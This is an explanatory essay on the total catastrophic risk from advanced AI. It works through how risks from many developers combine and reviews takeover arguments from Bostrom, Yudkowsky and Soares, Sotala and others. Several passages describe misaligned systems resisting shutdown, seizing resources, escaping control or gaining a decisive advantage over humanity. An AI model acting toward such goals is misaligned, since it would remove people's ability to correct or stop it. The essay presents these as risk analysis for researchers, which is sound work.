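# The total catastrophic risk from advanced AI: many systems, many actors

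## What does the total catastrophic risk from AI mean?

The total catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe by a given date, counting all systems, developers and users together. Some writers call this aggregate, overall or ecosystem risk. It differs from the danger of any one model, much as the chance of a reactor accident in a country differs from the chance of one at a single power station.

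Early writing on the subject mostly made single-system arguments, in which the danger comes from one machine. In the scenario that readers tend to remember from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, one very capable system with the wrong goals gains a decisive advantage, meaning enough of a lead in power to overcome all opposition, and humanity loses control of its future. By 2021 many specialists were worried about a wider range of scenarios. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked 135 researchers to suppose that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) and to divide their probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. Of the 75 who replied, 69% had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field, and "other"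 had the highest median probability, 20%. The drop may only mean that respondents now expected a different disaster to come first. Because everyone had to assume a catastrophe, the answers also don't measure how likely one is. They do explain why people began asking about the total risk, because if disaster can come by several routes and through anybody's system, making one system safe removes only part of the danger.

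### Total, absolute, marginal and net risk

This hypothetical example has three AI developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, and one danger from outside the AI industry, a natural pandemic. It covers the period up to 2050 and defines a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity. A terrorist group wants to engineer a virus but can't do it without help. Any one of the three developers' models would provide enough help to give the group a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe. Cedar also runs a careless laboratory, which creates an independent 1% chance that one of its experimental systems escapes control and causes a catastrophe.

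The total risk is the chance that at least one of these things happens: 1 − (0.97 × 0.99), or about 4%.

Absolute risk is the full risk one developer poses, before any comparison with others. It is 3% each for Alder and Birch and about 4% for Cedar. These add up to about 10%, far more than the total risk, because the sum includes the same terrorist plot three times.

Marginal risk is what one developer adds to a stated baseline, the baseline being the situation with which the comparison starts:

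marginal risk = P(catastrophe in the baseline with the developer added) − P(catastrophe in the baseline)

A developer's marginal risk depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a world in which the other two developers' models are on sale, Alder's marginal risk is zero, because the terrorists would go to Birch if Alder withdrew its model. Birch's is zero for the same reason. Cedar's is about one percentage point, all of it from the laboratory. The three marginal risks add up to about one point, far less than the total of 4%. If the baseline is instead a world without modern AI, Alder's marginal risk is three points, although nothing at Alder has changed. A marginal risk quoted without its baseline is incomplete, which matters a good deal when a company quotes it while deciding whether to release a model.

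The case of Alder is more realistic than it may look. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the level of risk. They compared the problem to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Baselines also matter for accidents. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, points out that accidents happen without AI, so AI makes them worse only if it does more accidental harm than the systems it replaces. It could do so if it is cheap and error-prone, or if it fails rarely but on a much larger scale.

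Net risk is the change that AI makes to the probability of catastrophe from any cause. Suppose that the only danger apart from AI is a natural pandemic, which without AI has a 6% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2050. If AI-designed vaccines cut this to 4%, the chance of a catastrophe from any cause is 1 − (0.97 × 0.99 × 0.96), or about 7.8%, which is 1.8 percentage points higher than without AI. If the vaccines cut the pandemic risk to 1% instead, the overall chance is about 4.9%, which is 1.1 points lower than without AI. The total risk from AI is 4% in both cases. People who say that AI is dangerous may therefore agree on the facts with people who say that it makes the world safer, because the first group may mean total risk and the second net risk.

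Net risk is also narrower than the balance of all the good and harm that AI does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a survey about AI's benefits, reports forecasts of more than a million fewer deaths from certain diseases and a ten-year rise in life expectancy if AI progresses rapidly. These gains may be worth a great deal, but they affect net risk only to the extent that they make a catastrophe less likely.

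### How much harm, and by when

Readers can assess an estimate of the total risk, such as 5%, or compare it with another estimate only if they know how much harm counts as catastrophic, by what date the harm must occur, and what AI must have done to cause it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a global catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which is more than 800 million people at today's population. The 1918 influenza would not have qualified. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) puts its toll at 50 to 100 million, well short of a tenth of the world's population at the time. That paper also sets its threshold for "catastrophic" at roughly 10% of humanity, but it counts people affected rather than killed, so mass unemployment could qualify without any deaths.

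*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a much lower threshold. It asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over five years, and its highest grade of severity began at one million deaths, $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale harm to things such as democratic norms. Covid-19 killed several million people. The financial threshold is even easier to reach. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, and five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion, though only the share caused by AI would count. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, since a lasting authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They add that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. The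 panel's probabilities for the highest grade therefore cover outcomes ranging from mass death to $100 billion in fraud losses.

Extinction is the clearest threshold but in some ways the oddest, since the death of 99% of humanity would not meet it. Many writers prefer the term "existential catastrophe" for this reason. Bales uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which also includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or a permanent dictatorship. Bostrom's 2013 definition refers to Earth-originating intelligent life, so it is debatable whether a future with thriving machines and no people would count as a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) deliberately limits its definition to humanity.

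Definitions like these are hard to turn into questions that forecasters can answer. The Forecasting Research Institute tried in 2023, with 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were worried about it. It defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. This definition is precise but leaves out much of what worries people. An AI system could seize power and run a booming economy, with some millions of people still living under it, without meeting either threshold for collapse.

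The same group of forecasters can rate an AI catastrophe as likely or unlikely depending on how severe an event must be to count. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 5%, even assuming rapid AI progress. Estimates can also drop when the threshold rises from a tenth of humanity to all of it. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that experts in a 2022 tournament had estimated the risks by 2100, from any cause, at 20% for the death of a tenth of humanity and 6% for extinction.

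The size of a risk estimate also depends on the period it covers. A danger with a steady 0.1% chance of striking each year has about a 2.5% chance of striking within 25 years and a 63% chance within a thousand. Karger described an example among the 2023 participants. The sceptics put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 0.1%, but gave a 30% chance to a set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. That set was broader, including the loss of half the population combined with a large fall in wellbeing, so the longer period does not explain the whole increase. Still, anyone who heard only the 0.1% figure would conclude that the sceptics thought AI was nearly harmless.

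### "Caused by AI" and "AI was involved"

The causal clause is the easiest of the three to overlook. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its 2026 survey refers in one place to a catastrophe "directly caused by AI" and elsewhere to an "AI-related" one. The forecasters' written reasons suggest that this difference in wording matters. Those who attributed most of the world's catastrophic risk to AI argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others disagreed and considered the risks that do not involve AI substantial. Some of this disagreement is probably about what "caused" means.

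In the natural pandemic example, a hospital network uses Birch's model to sort laboratory results, and the model misses the first cases. AI was certainly involved, but whether it caused the catastrophe depends on what would have happened without it. If human staff would have missed the same cases, AI made no difference. If the staff would have caught those cases and contained the outbreak, the catastrophe would not have happened without AI, even though the virus caused all the deaths.

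This "but for" test can include catastrophes that AI doesn't directly cause. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of a nuclear war. Better data collection and processing from AI might let one state track another's missiles and submarines, which were previously safe from a first strike. The other state, afraid of losing its ability to retaliate, would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis. A forecaster who counts only catastrophes "directly caused by AI" would leave this war out, even though AI made it more likely. But including it is difficult in practice, because after such a war it might be impossible to establish whether the crisis would have ended the same way without AI.

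Clarke and colleagues used an even broader definition, counting any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader noticed that this seemed to include a nuclear war that a well-behaved AI system would have prevented if someone had built one in time. The survey's organisers replied that they had intended to include such cases and should have made this clear to respondents. On their definition, a natural pandemic is an AI catastrophe if better AI would have stopped it. Building too little AI and building too much therefore both add to the same figure, although they call for opposite remedies. It is cleaner to limit total risk to catastrophes that would not have happened without AI, and to account for the disasters that AI might prevent under net risk.

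Even the "but for" test can give different answers for AI as a whole and for a single firm. The terrorists in the example would have failed if nobody had built modern AI, but if Alder alone had never existed, they would have used Birch's model. By this test, AI as a whole caused the catastrophe, but no single developer's presence in the market did.

### The pathways

A pathway is a causal route from AI to catastrophe. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed dividing pathways into accident, misuse and structure. They objected to the then-common habit of sorting every AI risk into accident or misuse, which draws attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the technology or the system that malfunctioned. Later writers often separate misalignment from other accidents, which makes four categories.

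Misuse is deliberate harm by people who use AI as a tool, such as the terrorists with their virus. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and it can be more dangerous if it pursues them competently. In an accident, nobody intends harm and the system need not have a wrong goal. For example, software that runs a power grid fails, or a laboratory lets a dangerous model leak. Structural harm arises when AI changes the circumstances in which people compete and decide, so that many people's reasonable choices add up to damage that no one intends. One example is gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural harm with an older technology, the railway. On one reading of the origins of the First World War, Europe's interlocking railway timetables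 forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them.

Other authors divide the risks differently. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs, which correspond fairly closely to misuse, structural harm, accident and misalignment. Grey and Segerie use misuse, misalignment and systemic risk as their main categories, and treat accidents and competitive pressure as amplifiers of all three. Categories can also overlap. Saeri and colleagues have one category for weapons and cyberattacks and another for dangerous capabilities, and they acknowledge that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. A list of pathways helps ensure that nothing is missing, but adding up the risk from each one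 can count the same catastrophe twice.

### Four positions

People who agree on all these definitions can still disagree about how large the total is and what drives it. One position is that most of the risk comes from a single decisive failure. The philosopher John Hawthorne and co-authors break the argument for this into two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If both are true, every other danger adds little. A second position puts most of the risk in interactions among many systems and actors. Bales assumes a world that no single actor dominates and in which no AI agent has boundless ambitions, and argues that harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment could still make one another worse until they amounted to an existential catastrophe. Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to study. A third position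 is that society's defences will keep the total small. Some forecasters in the institute's 2026 survey expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before any disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. A fourth position is that AI removes more danger than it adds, by preventing pandemics or wars. This is a claim about net risk, so it could be true even if the total risk from AI were large, as long as AI removed even more risk.

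## How do the risks from many systems and actors combine?

If each of ten developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does can be from 1% to 10%. Where it falls in that range depends on how much their failures tend to happen together.

### Independent risks

The simplest case is independence, in which learning that one developer has failed tells an observer nothing about the others. The easiest way to the answer is through the chance that nothing goes wrong. Each developer avoids a catastrophe with probability 0.99, so all ten avoid one with probability 0.99^10, or about 0.904. The remaining 9.6% is the chance that at least one of them fails. For sources with risks p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ:

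total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Simple addition would have given 10%, which is close enough for most purposes. With two sources, the formula gives p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂. The last term is the chance that both disasters happen, which addition counts twice. This overlap is tiny for small risks, but it grows quickly. Ten independent risks of 10% each add up to 100%, but the true total is 65%. Ten risks of 20% add up to 200%, which is impossible for a probability. As a rough guide, addition is safe while the sum stays below about 10%, where it overstates the total by at most half a percentage point.

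When survival chances are multiplied, working on the danger humanity is least likely to survive can do more good, even if it raises that chance only slightly. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives the example of two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the first chance from 4% to 9% makes the overall chance of survival 3.6% (9% × 40%), while doubling the second from 40% to 80% makes it only 3.2% (4% × 80%). Surviving the second catastrophe helps little if the first one kills everybody. In experiments, 2,072 participants divided an imaginary $100 million among three such risks. They spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive.

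When both risks are small, cutting either one by a percentage point raises the chance of survival by nearly the same amount. If the risks are 2% and 10%, cutting the smaller by one point raises the chance of survival by 0.90 points, and cutting the larger by one point raises it by 0.98. The difference therefore matters mostly to people who think at least one of the dangers is very likely to be fatal.

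### Dependence

Real developers are not independent. They train on similar data with similar methods, and their models share some flaws. Two limits hold however the risks are related:

largest single risk ≤ total risk ≤ sum of all the risks

The total risk is the chance that at least one disaster happens, so it can't be lower than the largest single risk. It also can't exceed the sum of the individual risks, because that sum counts every outcome with a disaster at least once. The total equals the largest single risk under complete dependence, when the less likely disasters happen only if the most likely one does. It equals the sum when no two of the disasters can happen together.

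Most cases lie in between. Suppose all ten developers use the same training method, and there is a 10% chance that the method has a hidden flaw. If it does, each developer independently has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and if it doesn't, nobody causes one. Each developer's own risk is still 10% × 10%, or 1%, but the total is now 10% × (1 − 0.9^10), or about 6.5%. If the flaw were less likely to exist but more dangerous, so that each developer's own risk stayed at 1%, the total would be even lower.

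| How the ten 1% risks are related | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 10% |
| Independent | 9.6% |
| Shared flaw: 10% likely, then 10% risk for each developer | 6.5% |
| Shared flaw: 2% likely, then 50% risk for each developer | 2.0% |
| Complete dependence | 1% |

How the risks are related also affects how much a remedy helps. If ten developers' risks are independent, closing one developer lowers the total by about 0.9 percentage points. In the example with the 10% flaw, closing one lowers it by only 0.4 points, because the other nine still have the flaw. Finding and fixing the flaw would remove the whole 6.5%. If the risks are completely dependent, closing one developer doesn't lower the total at all.

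Shared flaws lower the total risk in the table only if each developer's own risk stays at 1%, and whatever leads developers to share flaws may well raise that risk. Suppose competition pushes all ten developers to adopt a hastily tested method with a 20% chance of being flawed. Each developer's risk is then 2% and the total is 13%, which is higher than if they had remained independent at 1% each.

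Dependence can also be negative, so that one disaster makes another less likely. Miller, in *When two existential risks are better than one*, gives the example of hostile superhuman AI and the "great filter". The filter is a supposed barrier that stops nearly all civilisations from spreading through space, which would explain why astronomers see no sign of them. An AI that destroyed its makers might well spread through space, so it is a poor candidate for the filter. Miller assumes in the models that humanity faces at most one of these two perils, so the probability of facing either is the sum of their probabilities.

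Forecasters can add risks together if they define their categories so that they don't overlap. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* adds a 5.7% risk from losing control of AI to a 6.0% risk from other AI-related catastrophes, for a total of 11.7%. It counts any mixture of the two as loss of control, so nothing is counted twice.

### Combined risk in *The Precipice*

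The best-known attempt to combine risks from different sources is Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). *A critique of The Precipice* faults how Ord's chapter on the risk landscape sets priorities, but calls the chapter's treatment of how risks combine "very solid" and credits it with bringing out some counterintuitive results.

Ord's estimates show how much correlation between risks can change the total. According to the review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he puts the overall chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years at one in six. The largest component is unaligned AI, at 1 in 10. Engineered pandemics and unforeseen man-made risks are at 1 in 30 each, and a group of other man-made risks is at 1 in 50. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage are at 1 in 1,000 each, and the natural risks are smaller still. The figures sum to about 19%.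 If the risks were independent, the total would be a little under 18%, and if they were completely dependent, it would be 10%, the AI risk alone. Ord's one in six, or about 17%, is near the top of that range. That would fit a mild positive correlation, although the figures are too round to prove one.

For these estimates, correlation can at most cut the total roughly in half. The AI estimate matters more. *Critical review of The Precipice* points out that Ord attributes roughly ten of the 17 percentage points to unaligned AI. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that each number could easily be a factor of three too high or too low, and questions whether even that range is wide enough. If the AI risk were 30% instead of 10%, with everything else unchanged and independent, the total would rise to about 36%, and if it were one in 30, the total would fall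 to about 12%. When time is limited, improving the largest entry in an estimate like this one should therefore come before studying correlations among the small ones.

### From one year to many

The independence formula also converts a yearly risk into a risk over decades, with years taking the place of developers. If the chance of catastrophe is p every year, the chance of at least one in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A steady 1% a year becomes 9.6% over ten years, 22% over 25 years and 63% over a century. Conversely, a 10% risk over 25 years corresponds to about 0.42% a year.

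Ord used the same arithmetic in reverse to argue that natural dangers must be small. Humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1% per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion. Ord puts the natural risk at one in 10,000 per century, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). This argument doesn't work for advanced AI, because it has hardly any track record.

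A constant yearly risk is also a strong assumption. If the risk starts at 0.1% and doubles every year as systems become more capable, the total risk is about 3% after five years and 72% after ten. Five years without a catastrophe would then be very weak evidence that the next five will be safe.

The risks in different years may also not be independent. Suppose experts think it equally likely that AI carries no risk of catastrophe or a 2% risk every year. The risk in the first year is then 1%. Over 50 years the total is 32%, not the 39% that a steady 1% would give, because in half of the possible cases there was never any danger. Each year without a disaster is also some evidence that the technology is safe, and after 50 such years the risk for the next year would be about 0.5%. If the risk keeps doubling instead, a quiet period can come just before the greatest danger, so how reassuring a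 good record is depends on which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

### When the first developer settles the outcome

So far, we have assumed that each developer has a separate chance of causing a catastrophe. Some people expect something closer to a race, in which the first sufficiently powerful system determines the outcome for everyone. They expect that system to stop anyone from building a dangerous one later if it is well aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals it is supposed to, and to destroy humanity if it is not.

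Suppose each developer independently has an 80% chance of reaching this lethal level of capability, and the first to reach it has a 10% chance of having aligned its system well enough. With one developer, the risk is 80% × 90%, or 72%. With two, the chance that at least one reaches it is 1 − 0.2², or 96%, and the risk is 96% × 90%, or 86.4%. With three, the chance that at least one reaches it is 99.2%, and the risk is 89.28%.

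The third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points of risk, although it would pose a 72% risk working alone. It makes a difference only if both of the others fail to reach the lethal level, which has a 4% chance (20% × 20%), and 72% of 4% is 2.88%. In the other 96% of cases, another developer has already decided the outcome or will. The risk can never exceed 90%, however many developers join, because the winner has a 10% chance of having got alignment right.

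Without such protection, if any misaligned system could destroy humanity regardless of which came first, the three risks of 72% would combine to about 98%. Assuming that the first system determines the outcome therefore lowers the total somewhat, but it lowers the third developer's contribution much more.

Small risks, by contrast, can often simply be added together. If each developer has a 1% chance of reaching the lethal level, instead of 80%, and the chance of alignment stays at 10%, then one developer poses a 0.9% risk, two pose about 1.8% and three about 2.7%. The third adds almost as much risk as the first because the other two will probably never reach the lethal level.

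But it matters why the risk is small. Suppose that each developer has an 80% chance of reaching the lethal level, as before, but a 99% chance of having aligned its system. The risk is 0.8% with one developer, 0.96% with two and 0.992% with three. The third adds only about 0.03 percentage points, even though all these risks are small. An extra developer adds little risk whenever another developer would probably have reached the lethal level anyway, whether that other developer's system was aligned or not.

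The example also assumes that a new competitor doesn't change how the others behave, which is doubtful. If the third developer's arrival makes everyone hurry, and the chance of adequate alignment drops from 10% to 5%, the total rises to about 94%. The third developer would then add nearly eight percentage points instead of three, mostly by making its rivals more dangerous. Another developer may also make a pause harder to agree on. But if the developers' chances of technical success are closely linked because they all depend on the same scientific breakthrough, a third developer adds even less than in the original example.

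### Conjunctive and disjunctive arguments

Some arguments about the total risk are conjunctive, meaning that a disaster requires several conditions to hold together, while others are disjunctive, meaning that any one of several conditions is enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that a conjunctive disaster can be no more probable than its least probable condition. A disjunctive disaster is at least as probable as its most probable condition. Four independent conditions with a probability of 80% each give a 41% chance of disaster if all four are necessary, and a 99.8% chance if one is enough.

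The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI is conjunctive. It multiplies the probabilities of six premises, all of which must hold. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argued in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) that any one of several routes could lead to disaster. In that case, humanity has to avoid every route to survive. Many cases mix the two forms. An engineered virus could cause a disaster through a terrorist attack, which needs both a willing group and a model capable of helping it, or through an escape from a careless laboratory, which needs neither.

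Kaj Sotala has worked out the disjunctive case in most detail. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Sotala objects to discussing AI risk only through the familiar story of a superintelligence that escapes and takes over the world. Critics can fairly reply that this story has too many specific details to be likely, but other routes to disaster may need few of them.

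An AI system might be dangerous without being superhuman at everything, if it were good enough at biological warfare, hacking or manipulating people. How good is enough would depend on the world's defences. The system wouldn't have to escape, because its owners might release it to beat a competitor or because they trusted it. They might also keep it as an adviser whose advice had always been so good that no employee dared to overrule it. Nor would it need a decisive advantage. Sotala defines a "major strategic advantage" as enough power to pose a catastrophic risk, with a threshold of ten million deaths, far fewer than a tenth of humanity.

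Combining such options produces different scenarios. In one, companies and governments hand over decisions to AI systems, a few at a time, until they can no longer do without the systems. In another, many developers build prototypes with the wrong goals. Each prototype has a poor chance of defeating humanity, but it acts anyway because a rival system might act first and leave it with no chance. Each system is then riskier than it would be alone, because rivals give it a reason to attack early when it would otherwise have waited. Estimating each system's risk in isolation and then applying the independence formula would therefore give too low a total.

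A long list of routes does not by itself make disaster likely. In an earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala noted that the routes to a decisive advantage are not mutually exclusive. An AI system that had gradually gained a great deal of power might later find a way to make itself far more powerful. Adding the probabilities of those two routes would count that future twice. Dividing a scenario into variants doesn't add risk either, since a 6% scenario split into three 2% versions still totals 6%. Sotala's list makes it harder to dismiss AI risk by finding a flaw in one story, but it includes no estimate of the size of the risk.

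### The multiple stage fallacy

Conjunctive arguments have the opposite weakness, because dividing almost anything into enough steps can make it look improbable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, named this the multiple stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts the standard example, a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver published in August 2015. Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. Six 50% chances multiply to about 1.6%, and Silver's forecast was 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. By Silver's numbers, he had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of winning the nomination.

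Multiplication was not the mistake. The probability that A, B and C all happen is always

P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

The difficulty is in estimating each stage's probability given the earlier ones. The probability for the fifth stage should be the one a forecaster would hold after watching Trump win the first four, when he would evidently be a stronger candidate than the forecaster had thought. A burglar who has to get through five locked doors, with a 50% chance of holding the key to each, has about a 3% chance of getting through if the locks are all different. If one key opens all of them, the chance is 50%, because a burglar who opens the first door will open the rest. Silver certainly knew the rule. Arbital's explanation is that people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they see it happen.

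A second error is to treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates to avoid one. Yudkowsky wrote, in the original text that *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* reproduces, that this error did not appear to play a critical role in Silver's forecast. The arithmetic supports him, since removing one of the six stages raises the result only from 1.6% to 3.1%.

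The remaining problem is that people tend to choose moderate probabilities. If six stages should each be given 90%, the overall chance is 53%, but a cautious forecaster who gives each one 70% will get 12%. A sceptic can also lower the estimate by adding more stages.

Yudkowsky concluded that people should not use the method at all. He gave as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that people frozen after death could one day be revived. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman agreed that people can misuse the method. But that is a weak reason to give it up, because a forecaster who guesses the final probability directly still makes assumptions about the stages, and nobody else can see or correct them. Silver's forecast is also weak evidence of a general bias, since a single surprising result can't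 show that a low probability was wrong, and Arbital concedes that Silver may have been right to start with one. It is better to keep the stages and check whether each is necessary and whether its probability assumes that all the earlier ones have happened.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake. Someone who lists many routes to disaster and slightly overestimates the probability of each will end up with a very large total. Ten independent routes with a true probability of 1% each give a total of 9.6%. If a forecaster puts each at 3%, which still sounds low, the total is 26%. The post adds that people rarely show this calculation. More often they just say that the case for disaster is disjunctive and leave the listener to imagine a large number. The combined risk can't exceed the sum of the individual risks, which gives a useful test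 of such claims. If nobody can name more than ten routes, and nobody can give any of them more than a 1% chance, the total can't be above 10%.

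## Would one well-aligned system be enough to make the world safe?

The best-known argument about AI risk has three premises. Somebody builds an AI system that can overpower humanity, the system's goals differ by default from what people want, and it gains a decisive advantage before anyone can stop it. All three must be true, but supporters of the argument think each is so likely that the combined probability is still high. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made this single-system argument familiar, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a version of it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

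An obvious remedy, given this argument, is to make sure that the first such system is well aligned, so that it could protect everyone from badly aligned systems that came later. Whether this would work depends mostly on the third premise and on what "aligned" means.

### The three premises

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the first premise in a chapter titled "We'd Lose". Its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, discusses why it would be hard to contain or keep up with a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at almost every mental task. Superintelligence may not be necessary. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems with only human-level ability could win through their numbers, because they might quickly rival humanity in population and resources. The essay compares them to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who try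 to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* traces the second premise to two of Bostrom's ideas. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system of any level of intelligence can have almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible kills everyone, because people might turn it off and their bodies contain useful material.

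These two ideas show that a capable system could have dangerous goals, but not that it probably will. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it probably will, because developers "grow" modern AI through training instead of designing it piece by piece, and a system that cares about people in the right way is a very narrow target. In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, another page of the supplement, they write that humanity is nowhere near being able to hit that target even 10% of the time.

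The third premise, that the system gains a decisive advantage, determines how much everyone else's systems matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one system has a 95% chance of gaining a decisive advantage by a given date. If it does, it has a 90% chance of being misaligned, and a catastrophe follows. If it is aligned, there is still a 5% chance of catastrophe. If no system gains the advantage, the chance of catastrophe is 20%. Then:

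total risk = (95% × 90%) + (95% × 10% × 5%) + (5% × 20%) ≈ 87%

The first term, the risk from a dominant misaligned system, accounts for 85.5 of those 87 points. When all three premises hold, the total risk is therefore close to the risk from the first such system. If the chance of a decisive advantage is only 30%, the total falls to about 41%, and a third of that comes from futures in which no system dominates.

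The premise also affects how much alignment reduces the total risk. If the dominant system were certain to be aligned, the total would fall from 87% to about 6% in the first case, but only from 41% to 15.5% in the second. The 15.5% figure is probably a little too high, since other developers could copy the method that worked.

### Would one system settle the outcome?

A lead of a few months matters more when the technology is moving quickly. Suppose the leading developer is three months ahead. If capability on some measure doubles every year, the leader's system is about 1.2 times as capable as its nearest rival. If it doubles every month, the leader's system is eight times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do AI research and so produce better AI researchers, could turn a short lead in time into a very large lead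 in capability.

Bostrom thought the leading project might gain a decisive advantage even without a fast takeoff, according to a reader's summary of *Superintelligence*. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, was more doubtful in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of the book's chapter on this question. One estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano noted that a 1,000-fold increase would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant objected that the team wouldn't need to outproduce everyone if it could defeat their armies or steal what they made. Christiano thought it more likely that governments would seize the team's assets by force.

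But Christiano agreed that very fast change could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. If the ability to do AI research suddenly became the resource that mattered most, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. Christiano and Bostrom therefore disagreed mainly about what would happen if progress were slower.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharp threshold. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, they compare AI to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.98 new ones, the reaction dies out. If each produces 1.02, the number of neutrons grows about 20,000-fold in 500 generations. Two AI systems that look almost equally good could likewise have very different effects. They also point out that ChatGPT had almost no comparable competitors when OpenAI released it. This argument is weaker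 because competitors later caught up, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, and OpenAI's lead didn't enable it to stop them. Crossing a threshold first is decisive only if the leader can use its new abilities against its rivals before they cross it too.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes the most detailed case against the third premise. The paper is about whether countries should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every mental task. It uses a hypothetical scale of numbered capability levels. A system might need to be at level 30 to dominate one at level 15, whereas supporters of a race seem to assume that at some point on the scale, a lead of one level is enough. Military power also depends on having large numbers of weapons, which factories need time to make. And if each improvement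 costs more than the last, the leader will find it harder to pull ahead than its rivals will to catch up.

Rivals can also copy the leader's model, either by training their own on its outputs, which is called distillation, or by stealing the file of numbers it consists of. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest protects against a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major AI companies assume China has probably already penetrated those companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but even he thought poor security gave China a clear path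 to competing. A state that couldn't copy the model might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

Stealing a model helps a rival developer catch up, but it doesn't necessarily create a rival AI. If a government steals a misaligned model and runs it unchanged, it and the original developer have systems with the same dangerous goals. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares count any collection of AI machinery as a single AI if its parts don't seriously compete with one another. Kokotajlo imagines up to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three best systems, so that about ten "minds" decide almost everything. The number of independent sets of goals could therefore be far smaller than the number of copies.

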